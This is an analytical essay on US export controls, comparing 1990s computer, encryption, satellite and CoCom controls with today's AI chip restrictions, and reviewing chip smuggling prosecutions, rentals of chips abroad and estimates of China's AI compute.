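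This is almost the reverse of encryption, where hundreds of foreign products were on sale. The limit on computers rose anyway, because ordinary American computers were overtaking it. The case for raising it in 1996 rested largely on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The study concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could already not be controlled, and that the same would be true of 7,000-MTOPS machines by 1997. In *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), GAO objected that the study offered no empirical evidence for this conclusion. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS.

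The justification for the 2002 increase was even weaker. The president's report to Congress named ten companies that would soon be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, capable of nearly 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten for *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Officials had relied on what the industry told them. The existing limit was not hurting the industry much, either. In 2001 exporters applied for only 16 licences for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved 15. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, so American companies now had looser rules than their competitors.

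GAO's best-known finding was about clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers, linked by a network, that divide a large calculation among themselves. By May 1999 people had used parts that anyone could buy to build clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. Eight of the fastest mass-market processors of August 2000 had a combined theoretical rating of about 28,000 MTOPS. GAO therefore called the whole system ineffective in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). The report quoted a warning from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

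Clusters were an imperfect replacement, however. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without software from a manufacturer, people had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move the data by hand. In October 2001 the Defense Department concluded that a cluster did not match a single fast computer, while the State Department maintained that clusters had made control impossible. GAO had called the controls ineffective in 2000, but in 2002 it complained that the higher limit would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build themselves. Both positions can be right if clusters defeated the controls for some kinds of work but were slower and more laborious to use for others. Over the following years, clusters became the normal way to build a supercomputer, so the State Department was right about the trend.

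The US government never formally abandoned its controls on computer exports. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending them, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law's requirements. The Wassenaar members replaced MTOPS with another measure of computer performance in December 2005.

### MTOPS and today's chip limits

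Today's limits share some of the old problems. Total processing performance, the main measure for AI chips, is a theoretical maximum, as MTOPS was. GAO's experts complained that MTOPS ignored how fast a computer could fetch data from memory and how well its parts were connected. Nvidia took advantage of the same omission with its H20, which combined modest processing power with very fast memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) partly corrected this in January 2026, when it set a limit on memory bandwidth for chips that qualify for case-by-case review.

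Clustering is in theory an even bigger problem for export controls now, since developers train every large AI model on a cluster, but the parts are easier to control than they were in 2000, when every computer shop sold them. To match the raw processing power of 10,000 H100s, a developer would need about 67,000 H20s, plus the electricity and connections to run them together. The H20 comes from one company, and sales stopped when the US government required a licence for it in April 2025. Building a big AI cluster from uncontrolled parts therefore requires a supplier that US controls don't cover, which in practice means a Chinese one.

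The remote-access rule goes further than any control of the 1990s because it counts the total computing power that a data centre supplies to Chinese-headquartered companies, so splitting the work among many weaker chips does not avoid it. But the rule covers only chips in data centres that serve such companies remotely, and cannot limit what a Chinese company assembles at home from Chinese parts.

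Officials also give similar reasons for relaxing the rules. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the January 2026 change in a press release, saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The new ceiling for case-by-case review, 21,000, is more than four times the 2022 threshold of 4,800. But a chip below the ceiling still needs a licence, whereas raising the limit in the 1990s generally let civilian buyers get the machines below it without one. The number of computer licences fell from 395 in the 1995 financial year to 42 in 1997.

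The Stanford study listed six things that affect how hard a computer is to control: its power, how easily owners can upgrade it, its size, how many are sold, whether resellers handle it, and the price of the cheapest version. It suggested that officials start to lose track at between 200 and several thousand units. By these criteria, AI chips would be hard to control. They are small, they pass through resellers, and the US government has approved licences to export hundreds of thousands of them to China. Their high price makes them easier to control, but the case for the chip controls still depends on GAO having been right to distrust the study.

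### Did CoCom work?

The longest precedent is CoCom, the allied committee on exports to the Soviet bloc, which lasted from 1949 to 1994. It had 17 members and no treaty. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno argue that such systems grow, leak and divide allies, but in ChinaTalk's history, Oskar Galeev and Girish Sastry say that CoCom worked.

CoCom's list was supposed to cover goods of military value, but in its early years it included typewriters. In 1976 a Pentagon report recommended that the United States control manufacturing know-how rather than finished products. Lewis gives similar advice today, which is to sell chips but withhold the machines that make them. Controls on know-how were hard to keep narrow because civilian and military factories used the same know-how. The Defense Department's list of critical technologies came to cover fifteen broad fields. In the 1980s the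 department still insisted on controlling personal computers, which *The Economist* remarked anyone could buy in a thousand places.

The Soviet Union worked hard to get around the list. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology, some sixty of them at the consulate near Silicon Valley. CoCom's own members also undermined it by requesting thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. The worst scandal involved milling machines that the Soviet navy used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine at first refused to sell them, but agreed after learning that French companies were already selling similar equipment. Toshiba Machine and its Norwegian partner, the state-owned Kongsberg, supplied the machines in the early 1980s, and the United States punished both companies when it found out.

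Yet the Soviet Union stayed behind. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s. Both figures come from supporters of strict controls. The second is usually cited as evidence that technology got past CoCom's controls, but it also supports the idea behind them, because stolen technology could have narrowed the gap only if access to it mattered.

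Lind and Mastanduno attribute most of the gap to the Soviet economy. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to try anything new. At one chemical plant, managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify turning the valve three times counterclockwise with both hands. Galeev and Sastry found similar waste in the Soviet archives, with a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer.

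This makes CoCom's effect hard to isolate. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that CoCom's impact became clear when the collapse of the Eastern bloc confirmed how poor the bloc's technology was, but a badly run economy would have had poor technology without any embargo. However, an economy that cannot copy what it imports has to keep importing, which makes an embargo more harmful. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, judged that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power.

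The two accounts disagree more about whether CoCom succeeded than about the facts. Lind and Mastanduno say that it clearly failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military rival, but that its success is less clear if the purpose was to preserve the West's lead. Galeev and Sastry say it worked without defining success, and by the end of their essay they call its results "mixed". Hanson's "probably" seems about right. CoCom delayed the Soviet Union, which was already slowing itself down, but nobody has shown how large the delay was.

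According to both accounts, the same policy is likely to be harder against China. Chinese companies compete abroad and are good at improving on imported technology, as they have shown with solar panels and batteries. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals they need. CoCom's decisions also applied to every member at once. The United States now negotiates with each government separately, and Chinese companies have used the gaps between announcements to stockpile equipment. The United States and its allies still hold most of the advanced technology, which is the only condition as favorable as before.

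### Satellites

Until the late 1990s, Chinese rockets launched American-made satellites. Then two American companies, Loral and Hughes, were accused of passing technology to China in the process. The House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate, and Congress moved commercial satellites to the munitions list in 1999. Most of them returned to Commerce Department control in 2014.

One American component could bring a European satellite under American rules, so European manufacturers had a good reason to stop using them. Lewis writes that the European Union subsidised replacements, that American companies lost market share, and that smaller American suppliers left the business. China kept developing its own rockets. Lewis gives no figures for the lost market share, and he does not separate the effect of the controls from that of the subsidies, which might have cost American suppliers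 some business anyway.

Foreign chipmakers also have an incentive to remove American technology, because the foreign direct product rules cover goods made abroad with it. Doing so is much harder for them than it was for European satellite makers, which could buy components from new suppliers nearby. A chip factory would have to replace machines that only a handful of companies can make.

### Choosing precedents by their features

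Lewis's list of failures also includes drones. The United States refused to sell them to Turkey, which developed its own and became a major exporter. He concedes a few successes, such as controls on the designs for parts of military jet engines. Supporters of the controls cite CoCom or enriched uranium instead. Either side can keep adding examples, but neither list shows how often controls fail. Failures are also easier to find, because a quiet propeller or a successful foreign competitor usually attracts more attention than a weapon that a country never managed to build.

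It would be fairer to decide first which features matter and then look for cases that share them. Three obvious features are the number of suppliers outside the United States, whether their governments agree with the control, and how fast the technology changes.

| Control | Suppliers outside the US | Allied agreement | Technical change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1990s | Hundreds of products, 35 countries | Weak | Slow for programs, fast for codebreaking | Most limits lifted in 2000 |
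| Fast computers, 1990s | Three Japanese companies, a few others | Fairly good until 2002 | Very fast | Limit rose almost a thousandfold |
| Satellites, from 1999 | Established European makers | Weak | Fairly slow | Most controls relaxed in 2014 |
| Soviet trade, 1949–94 | Many, mostly in member countries | Good, with many breaches | Varied by product | Lasted until after the Soviet collapse |
| AI chips, since 2022 | A few Chinese designers, short of advanced factories | Partial, strongest on chipmaking machines | Very fast | Still in force |

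Encryption resembles satellites more than it resembles AI chips. Foreign companies could already make both encryption and satellites, and their governments were willing to allow the sales. AI chips are closest to the fast computers of the 1990s, which also had few foreign suppliers and improved very quickly.

AI chips differ from the computers controlled earlier in two ways, one that makes controls easier to sustain and one that makes them harder. The old limits didn't last because the controlled machines used the same processors as office computers, which manufacturers sold everywhere in huge numbers. Data centres buy most of the top AI chips, so BIS can restrict those chips without restricting the ordinary computer trade. But the industry has more to lose this time. In 2004 China bought $780 million of American computers and components, about 3% of US exports of those goods. Jensen Huang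 put China's AI market alone at $50 billion in 2025.

The table leaves out how well the target country can make the product on its own, which may matter more than any factor it includes. In 1998 observers thought Russia was 3 to 10 years behind the West in computers, and China's machines depended on American chips. Five cases are too few to estimate a probability from, and anyone filling in the table already knows how four of them ended, which may bias the entries.

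Still, the computer controls suggest a different future for chip controls than the one critics predict from encryption. Encryption exporters won the right to sell products of any strength to almost anyone, whereas the government kept its controls on computers and raised the performance limit, sometimes before the market had caught up with it. If AI chips go the same way, the ceiling of 21,000 will rise to admit Nvidia's Blackwell chips once better chips are on sale in the United States, and officials will describe the change as keeping up with technology.

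## Smuggled and rented chips: what investigations and court cases show

In the 1990s American officials found only a handful of computers that had reached Russian or Chinese military institutes without permission. The AI chip cases are much bigger. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration over alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

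Chinese companies have also used large numbers of restricted chips by renting them in Southeast Asia. This was usually allowed, because officials had left a gap in the rules. People on both sides of the debate often count rented chips together with smuggled ones, since both give Chinese developers computing power that they could not buy. Treating rented chips as smuggled makes enforcement look worse than it was and hides the gap in the rules.

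### Renting chips outside China

Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, bought servers containing Nvidia chips, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains that this is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China.

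The arrangement worked because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long held that remote use of a computer was not an export. Exporters generally needed no licence to send advanced chips to a non-Chinese company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and once the chips were there, a customer in China could use them over the internet. Alibaba could run the same calculations whether it rented the servers in Malaysia or bought them for its own data centre there, but only buying them would have required a licence.

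Megaspeed's links to China make even its rental business a borderline case. Alibaba reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. Grunewald says Megaspeed looks almost like a Chinese company, or like a company holding chips that are really Alibaba's. The loan does not make Alibaba an owner, but if investigators established that Megaspeed's real headquarters were in China, its purchases would have needed licences, and it would be renting out illegally exported chips.

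The remote-access rule of November 2026 only partly closes the gap. A company of Megaspeed's size could exceed the rule's limit, equal to about 760 H100s, by renting out 1% of its chips to Chinese customers. But large rental contracts that were legal before the rule can continue until its grace period ends in mid-February 2027, and smaller ones can continue after that.

Chip rentals are good evidence for the critics' claim that the controls left Chinese companies with plenty of American computing power. But until November the government had no rule against most of these rentals, so they are no evidence for the critics' other claim, that it could not enforce its rules.

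The encryption controls also had legal workarounds, such as foreign software that strengthened weak American browsers, and Washington could not remove that software from a German bank's computers. Access to a rented chip is easier to cut off because the chip stays in a data centre outside China. The data centre's owner can end the contract, and has a reason to do so if it wants more Nvidia chips. But a Chinese developer that trains a model in Malaysia can copy the weights to China in a few hours and keep them after the contract ends, so closing the gap in 2026 does not affect models trained in 2025.

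### Megaspeed and the 50,000 chips

US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China physically. The company has denied this categorically.

Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald cites. That is more than three times the number of H200s that licensed buyers in mainland China have received since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025, which Grunewald estimates at about 40,000.

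In late 2025 Nvidia checked Megaspeed's stock at the US government's request. Grunewald writes that Nvidia found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Stanciuc (2026) also relies on Bloomberg in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, but she writes that Nvidia told US officials its hardware partners had sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually had.

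Chips that an inspector looked for and could not find may have gone to China, while chips missing from a sales list may have been in a warehouse that nobody thought to visit. An incomplete list could also explain why Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be, since its staff could have found every chip they knew about.

Nvidia said the following month that it had checked more warehouses, and later that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang has said that the company "counted every one". But Nvidia has not disclosed how many chips it found in the additional warehouses. It told officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment, and Nvidia declined to comment on that. On this evidence, the number of chips that Megaspeed cannot account for is between almost none and 50,000, and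 even a complete count would show only where the chips were on the day they were counted.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed that June. Yet Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Nvidia may not have broken its ban, because Megaspeed also bought through other companies. If one of them supplied these chips, Nvidia's ban did not stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia's newest products.

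In February 2025, before Nvidia stopped selling, Singapore's police and customs service opened an inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. The Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. They could not find out from Singaporean records alone. The ministry complains that Super Micro, the American server maker whose records the police wanted, gave limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI produced little help.

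In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive and no relation to Jensen Huang, had committed an offence over the declarations. But they warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

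The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. The Commerce Department also added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand now need a licence for anything covered by the US dual-use regulations, and officials will refuse applications by default.

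The Commerce Department's blacklisting of Megaspeed does not establish that the company diverted chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting chips, and points out that officials did not say in the rule that any diversion took place. Officials can blacklist a company because of such a risk, without the proof of wrongdoing that prosecutors would need. Megaspeed says it has cooperated with the American authorities, and it has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips.

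The Information reported a much larger alleged operation, in an article that Grunewald summarises. Alice Huang reportedly helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be nearly five times the disputed 50,000. The figure comes from two unnamed people who know her, and no court has tested it. Nobody has established how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

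### The Super Micro prosecution

The best evidence of large-scale smuggling comes from a New York case, because one of the defendants has confessed. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

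News reports sometimes confuse two figures in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, allegedly at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They allege that the whole scheme sent "massive quantities" there, but have not publicly put a value on the rest.

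The smaller figure, $510 million, would buy between 11,000 and 15,000 chips at the prices Megaspeed paid, which averaged about $34,000 a chip for all its imports and about $45,000 for the GB300s. Peter Barnett's low estimate of the number needed to train a leading model is 10,000. If prosecutors are right, one group delivered enough chips for a big training cluster in about three weeks, which counts against the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' argument that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches that are hard to combine into such a cluster. But the servers may have gone to several buyers, since the Justice Department refers to "customers" in China.

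Prosecutors call the buyer in Southeast Asia "Company-1". Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, reports that servers worth about $2.5 billion or more went to OBON, a little-known firm in Bangkok. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. It seems unlikely that one little-known firm was using that much. But this calculation can't show where the servers ended up, and the indictment charges three men and no company.

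Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break the export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw, who has left Super Micro's board, has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has yet to come before the court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. In August the company denied that anyone now in its senior leadership had known about the scheme, and said it was helping investigators (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Singapore's complaint about the company's limited cooperation concerns a different investigation, but it casts some doubt on the company's claim to be cooperating in this one.

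Liaw's trial was due to start in November 2026. Ron Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court moved it to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had demanded records from Super Micro that might matter to his defence. Before the trial, most of what is known about the scheme comes from prosecutors. Sun's guilty plea establishes that he took part in smuggling servers, but it does not prove Liaw's guilt or the full $2.5 billion alleged.

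Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived Super Micro's auditors about where the servers were and tried to deceive Commerce Department inspectors. If that is true, an inspection that finds the expected number of servers is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, whoever the buyer is.

### Other prosecutions

Several American cases involve a similar route, from a front company in the United States through Southeast Asia to China. In the newest, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, on 1 October 2026 (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026, *5G CATS*). The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers containing A100s, H100s and Nvidia's top gaming chips went to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false paperwork about who would use them. Prosecutors traced $176 million in wire payments (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors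 Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*).

A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner have pleaded guilty. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. Two other men face charges in that case, including the head of a large Chinese technology company's American subsidiary. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a smaller case in Florida. Its *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a case in which the defendants allegedly tried to buy chips from a California supplier.

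| American case | Chips or money alleged | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, August 2025 | Nvidia chips shipped from October 2022 to July 2025 | Two people charged |
| Tampa, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; agents stopped a further 50 H200s | Four people charged |
| Houston, late 2025 | $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | Company and owner pleaded guilty; two others charged |
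| Super Micro, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million diverted | One guilty plea; one trial due in March 2027; one defendant absent |
| California supplier, through Thailand | Chips worth millions of dollars, sought for China | Three people charged |
| Earthmade, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Owner arrested |

Asian governments have also brought cases. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers.

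Singapore charged four people and four companies in cases involving servers between February 2025 and July 2026. The country does not enforce other countries' export controls, so sending Nvidia chips to China against American rules is not in itself a crime in Singapore. Prosecutors have to show that somebody broke Singaporean law, for example by lying to a supplier about who would use the servers. Such fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the American charge of conspiring to break the export controls.

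One Singaporean defendant, the chief executive of Aperia, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty, Grunewald reports. Aperia was among the first firms in Southeast Asia to become an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, and Megaspeed was one too. Nvidia's approval was evidently a poor guide to whether the authorities would later investigate a customer, although an investigation or a charge does not show that Nvidia was wrong to approve the customer.

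Chinese financing filings, which Bloomberg reported in November 2026, indicate that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the filings, a company that distributes drones owns the servers and got them from an online liquor seller's subsidiary. Moonshot disputes the filings, which are not part of a prosecution.

If the filings are accurate, these servers are in China, so the gap in the American rules that allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in Malaysia would not cover them. Somebody would have had to bring them there, probably without the required licence. That could have happened long before Moonshot rented them, and the reported chain of owners does not explain how they entered the country. The filings do suggest how a leading developer might get smuggled chips by renting them, without importing any itself.

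### How far the cases can be trusted as evidence

Jensen Huang said in 2025 that he saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China, but in December 2026 he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers that contained them. The claim that some chips get past the controls used to depend on anonymous officials and traders' advertisements. Guilty pleas in New York and Texas now support it and have made Huang's earlier position untenable.

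The number of smuggled chips that get through is much harder to learn from court cases. Dennis puts the total for four of the American cases at about $974 million, but he counts only $510 million for the Super Micro case. Counting all the servers in that case would triple the total. Nobody knows what share of the smuggling investigators detect. If they detected half, $974 million would imply about $2 billion of smuggling, and if they detected a twentieth, nearly $20 billion.

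The known cases could also easily over-represent smugglers with American addresses, because American investigators can most easily obtain bank records in the United States and arrest people who live there or visit. Liaw and Sun were both in California when the FBI arrested them, while Chang, whom the Justice Department described as a fugitive, is from Taiwan. A scheme run entirely by companies in Asia, buying from dealers in Asia, would leave less evidence that an American prosecutor could use. Singapore's police had the opposite problem, because they needed records from the United States.

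A few big schemes also account for most of the known value. The Tampa case involved 400 exported A100s, while the Super Micro case may involve tens of thousands of chips. An estimate of the total could therefore be far too low if it missed one case like Super Micro, though missing ten like Tampa would barely change it. If Megaspeed smuggled 50,000 chips, that would probably outweigh all the American cases except Super Micro. If Megaspeed's lawyers found every chip, the suspected total would fall by the same amount.

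A rise in prosecutions can mean more smuggling or better enforcement, and the count alone does not show which. Critics cite the recent cases as proof that chips are getting past the controls, while officials say the same cases prove they are catching smugglers. A year without prosecutions would be even harder to interpret, since smuggling might have stopped or nobody might have been investigating it.

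Court cases are also slow. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that investigators had to reconstruct the shipments from payment and transport records months or years afterwards. The Los Angeles charges concern exports from 2022 to 2025, and the Super Micro charges concern purchases in 2024 and 2025. Since then, the US government has allowed some H200 sales to China, which gives Chinese buyers less reason to smuggle that chip but not better ones. Cases about smuggling since that change may not reach court until 2027 or 2028.

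The cases show fairly well how smugglers got their chips. Grunewald notes that in most of them, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for and got them anyway. Sellers could have asked more questions but had little financial reason to, because they earn as much from a server that ends up in China as from one that stays in Thailand. Some of this smuggling therefore looks preventable without new technology, if governments penalize careless sellers heavily enough. Governments didn't have this option with encryption programs that anyone could download, because there was no seller to penalize.

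### What an arrest can stop

If prosecutors had convicted Phil Zimmermann in the 1990s, the conviction would have had almost no effect on who could use PGP, his encryption program. Even seizing a thousand copies would not have made it harder for the next person to get one.

When agents intercepted the 50 H200s in the Tampa case, the buyers lost those chips and would have had to find another supplier. Breaking up a group that can move half a billion dollars' worth of servers in three weeks matters far more, because it also prevents the group's next shipments. Chips already in China are beyond the reach of American prosecutors, but their owners cannot copy them.

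This advantage lasts only if new smugglers do not quickly replace the ones in custody. Profits are high, and the repeated use of the same countries suggests that the route was not hard to learn. It is too early to tell from these cases whether arrests discourage others, because most of the shipments with known dates happened before the largest prosecutions began. Earlier enforcement might also have achieved more. Commerce started investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not blacklist it until November 2026, and by then the company had imported most or all of the chips now in dispute.

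## How much of China's AI compute gets past the controls

Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Court cases cannot provide a national total, so anyone estimating one has to combine company accounts, customs records, news reports and a good deal of guesswork. Plausible estimates for smuggling alone differ by a factor of five.

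### Adding up China's chips

In spring 2026 the analyst Aqib Zakaria published a full calculation of China's AI compute in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, covering chips sold up to about the end of 2025. He converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its maximum speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's. Nvidia's A100 has 32% of the H100's speed, so the 197,789 A100s that he thinks Chinese customers bought before the October 2022 rule count as 62,363 H100s.

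Those customers then bought about 121,000 A800s, a version of the A100 with slower links, which add 38,000 H100-equivalents. They also bought 116,000 H800s, each counted as one H100. An H20 counts as 15% of an H100, so 1.5 million of them add 224,000. AMD's chips add 22,000, which brings legal purchases to about 463,000 H100-equivalents.

For smuggled chips, Zakaria takes an earlier estimate of 140,000 for 2024 and adds 312,000 for 2025. The 2025 figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this 200,000 times to show how widely the totals vary. He ran another simulation for rented chips, starting from known projects such as ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and scaling up to account for unreported ones. Chinese chipmakers, mainly Huawei, add 904,000.

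| Source of China's compute, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

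On these figures, smuggled and rented chips make up 52% of the total, slightly more than Grunewald's "almost half". With the other two figures unchanged, the share would be 37% if both were at the bottom of their ranges and 70% if both were at the top. The 40,000 or so H200s that Grunewald thinks have entered China under licence since December 2025 are too few to change the share much.

China obtained most of this compute legally, because the rules don't stop it from renting chips, and rented chips outnumber smuggled ones by more than two to one.

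Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That reason seems wrong, because the chips in a training run exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and a developer in Beijing can easily wait a fraction of a second for a progress report. China's restrictions on exporting its users' data, which a reader raised in a comment on the article, are a better reason for doubt.

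There are two rough checks on the total. In a companion article in ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need for the models they train and run, and also got about 2.8 million. He had not seen Zakaria's number, though he warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The second check is a Chinese government speech, which the same reader pointed to, claiming 1,590,000 petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, about what an H100 performs at 16 bits. If the official meant 16-bit operations, the claim amounts to 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside the country. At 8 bits, it amounts to about 800,000.

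The unit also undercounts the H20, which runs finished models well. Counting each H20 as a full H100 would raise China's total to 4.1 million and cut the leaked share to 36%. The "almost half" figure therefore describes the compute China could use for training better than the compute it has for serving customers.

### Estimating what nobody declared

Zakaria's figure for 2024 comes from CNAS (2025), where Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips that year. Their range was from the low tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines two methods and puts the total up to the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

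For the first, they listed the alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025. These add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. They discounted the list because some allegations may be false, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Their central guess is that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, a rate based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

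That guess about the detection rate affects the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose that 150,000 of the H100-equivalents on the list reached China. If they are a quarter of all smuggled compute, the total is 600,000. If they are 80% of it, the total is under 190,000, and if they are 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch considers all of these detection rates possible.

The second method starts from dealers in China, where selling restricted chips is legal. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch multiplied the estimated number of dealers by the estimated annual sales of each, about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

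The published estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, Epoch modelled its dealer method on CNAS's, and Grunewald gave Epoch feedback. The estimates are also sensitive to single news stories. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges. Much of his disagreement with Epoch is about which chips people smuggled rather than how many. Epoch thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each with roughly the computing power of two and a half H100s.

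Customs records give a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the $34,000 a chip that Megaspeed paid on average, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 94,000 chips, a fifth of the 466,000 that Epoch thinks were smuggled. Either most of the smuggled chips took other routes or went unrecorded by Chinese customs too, or Epoch's figure is too high.

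The highest recent figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips, though some probably arrived in 2026, after the period Epoch covers.

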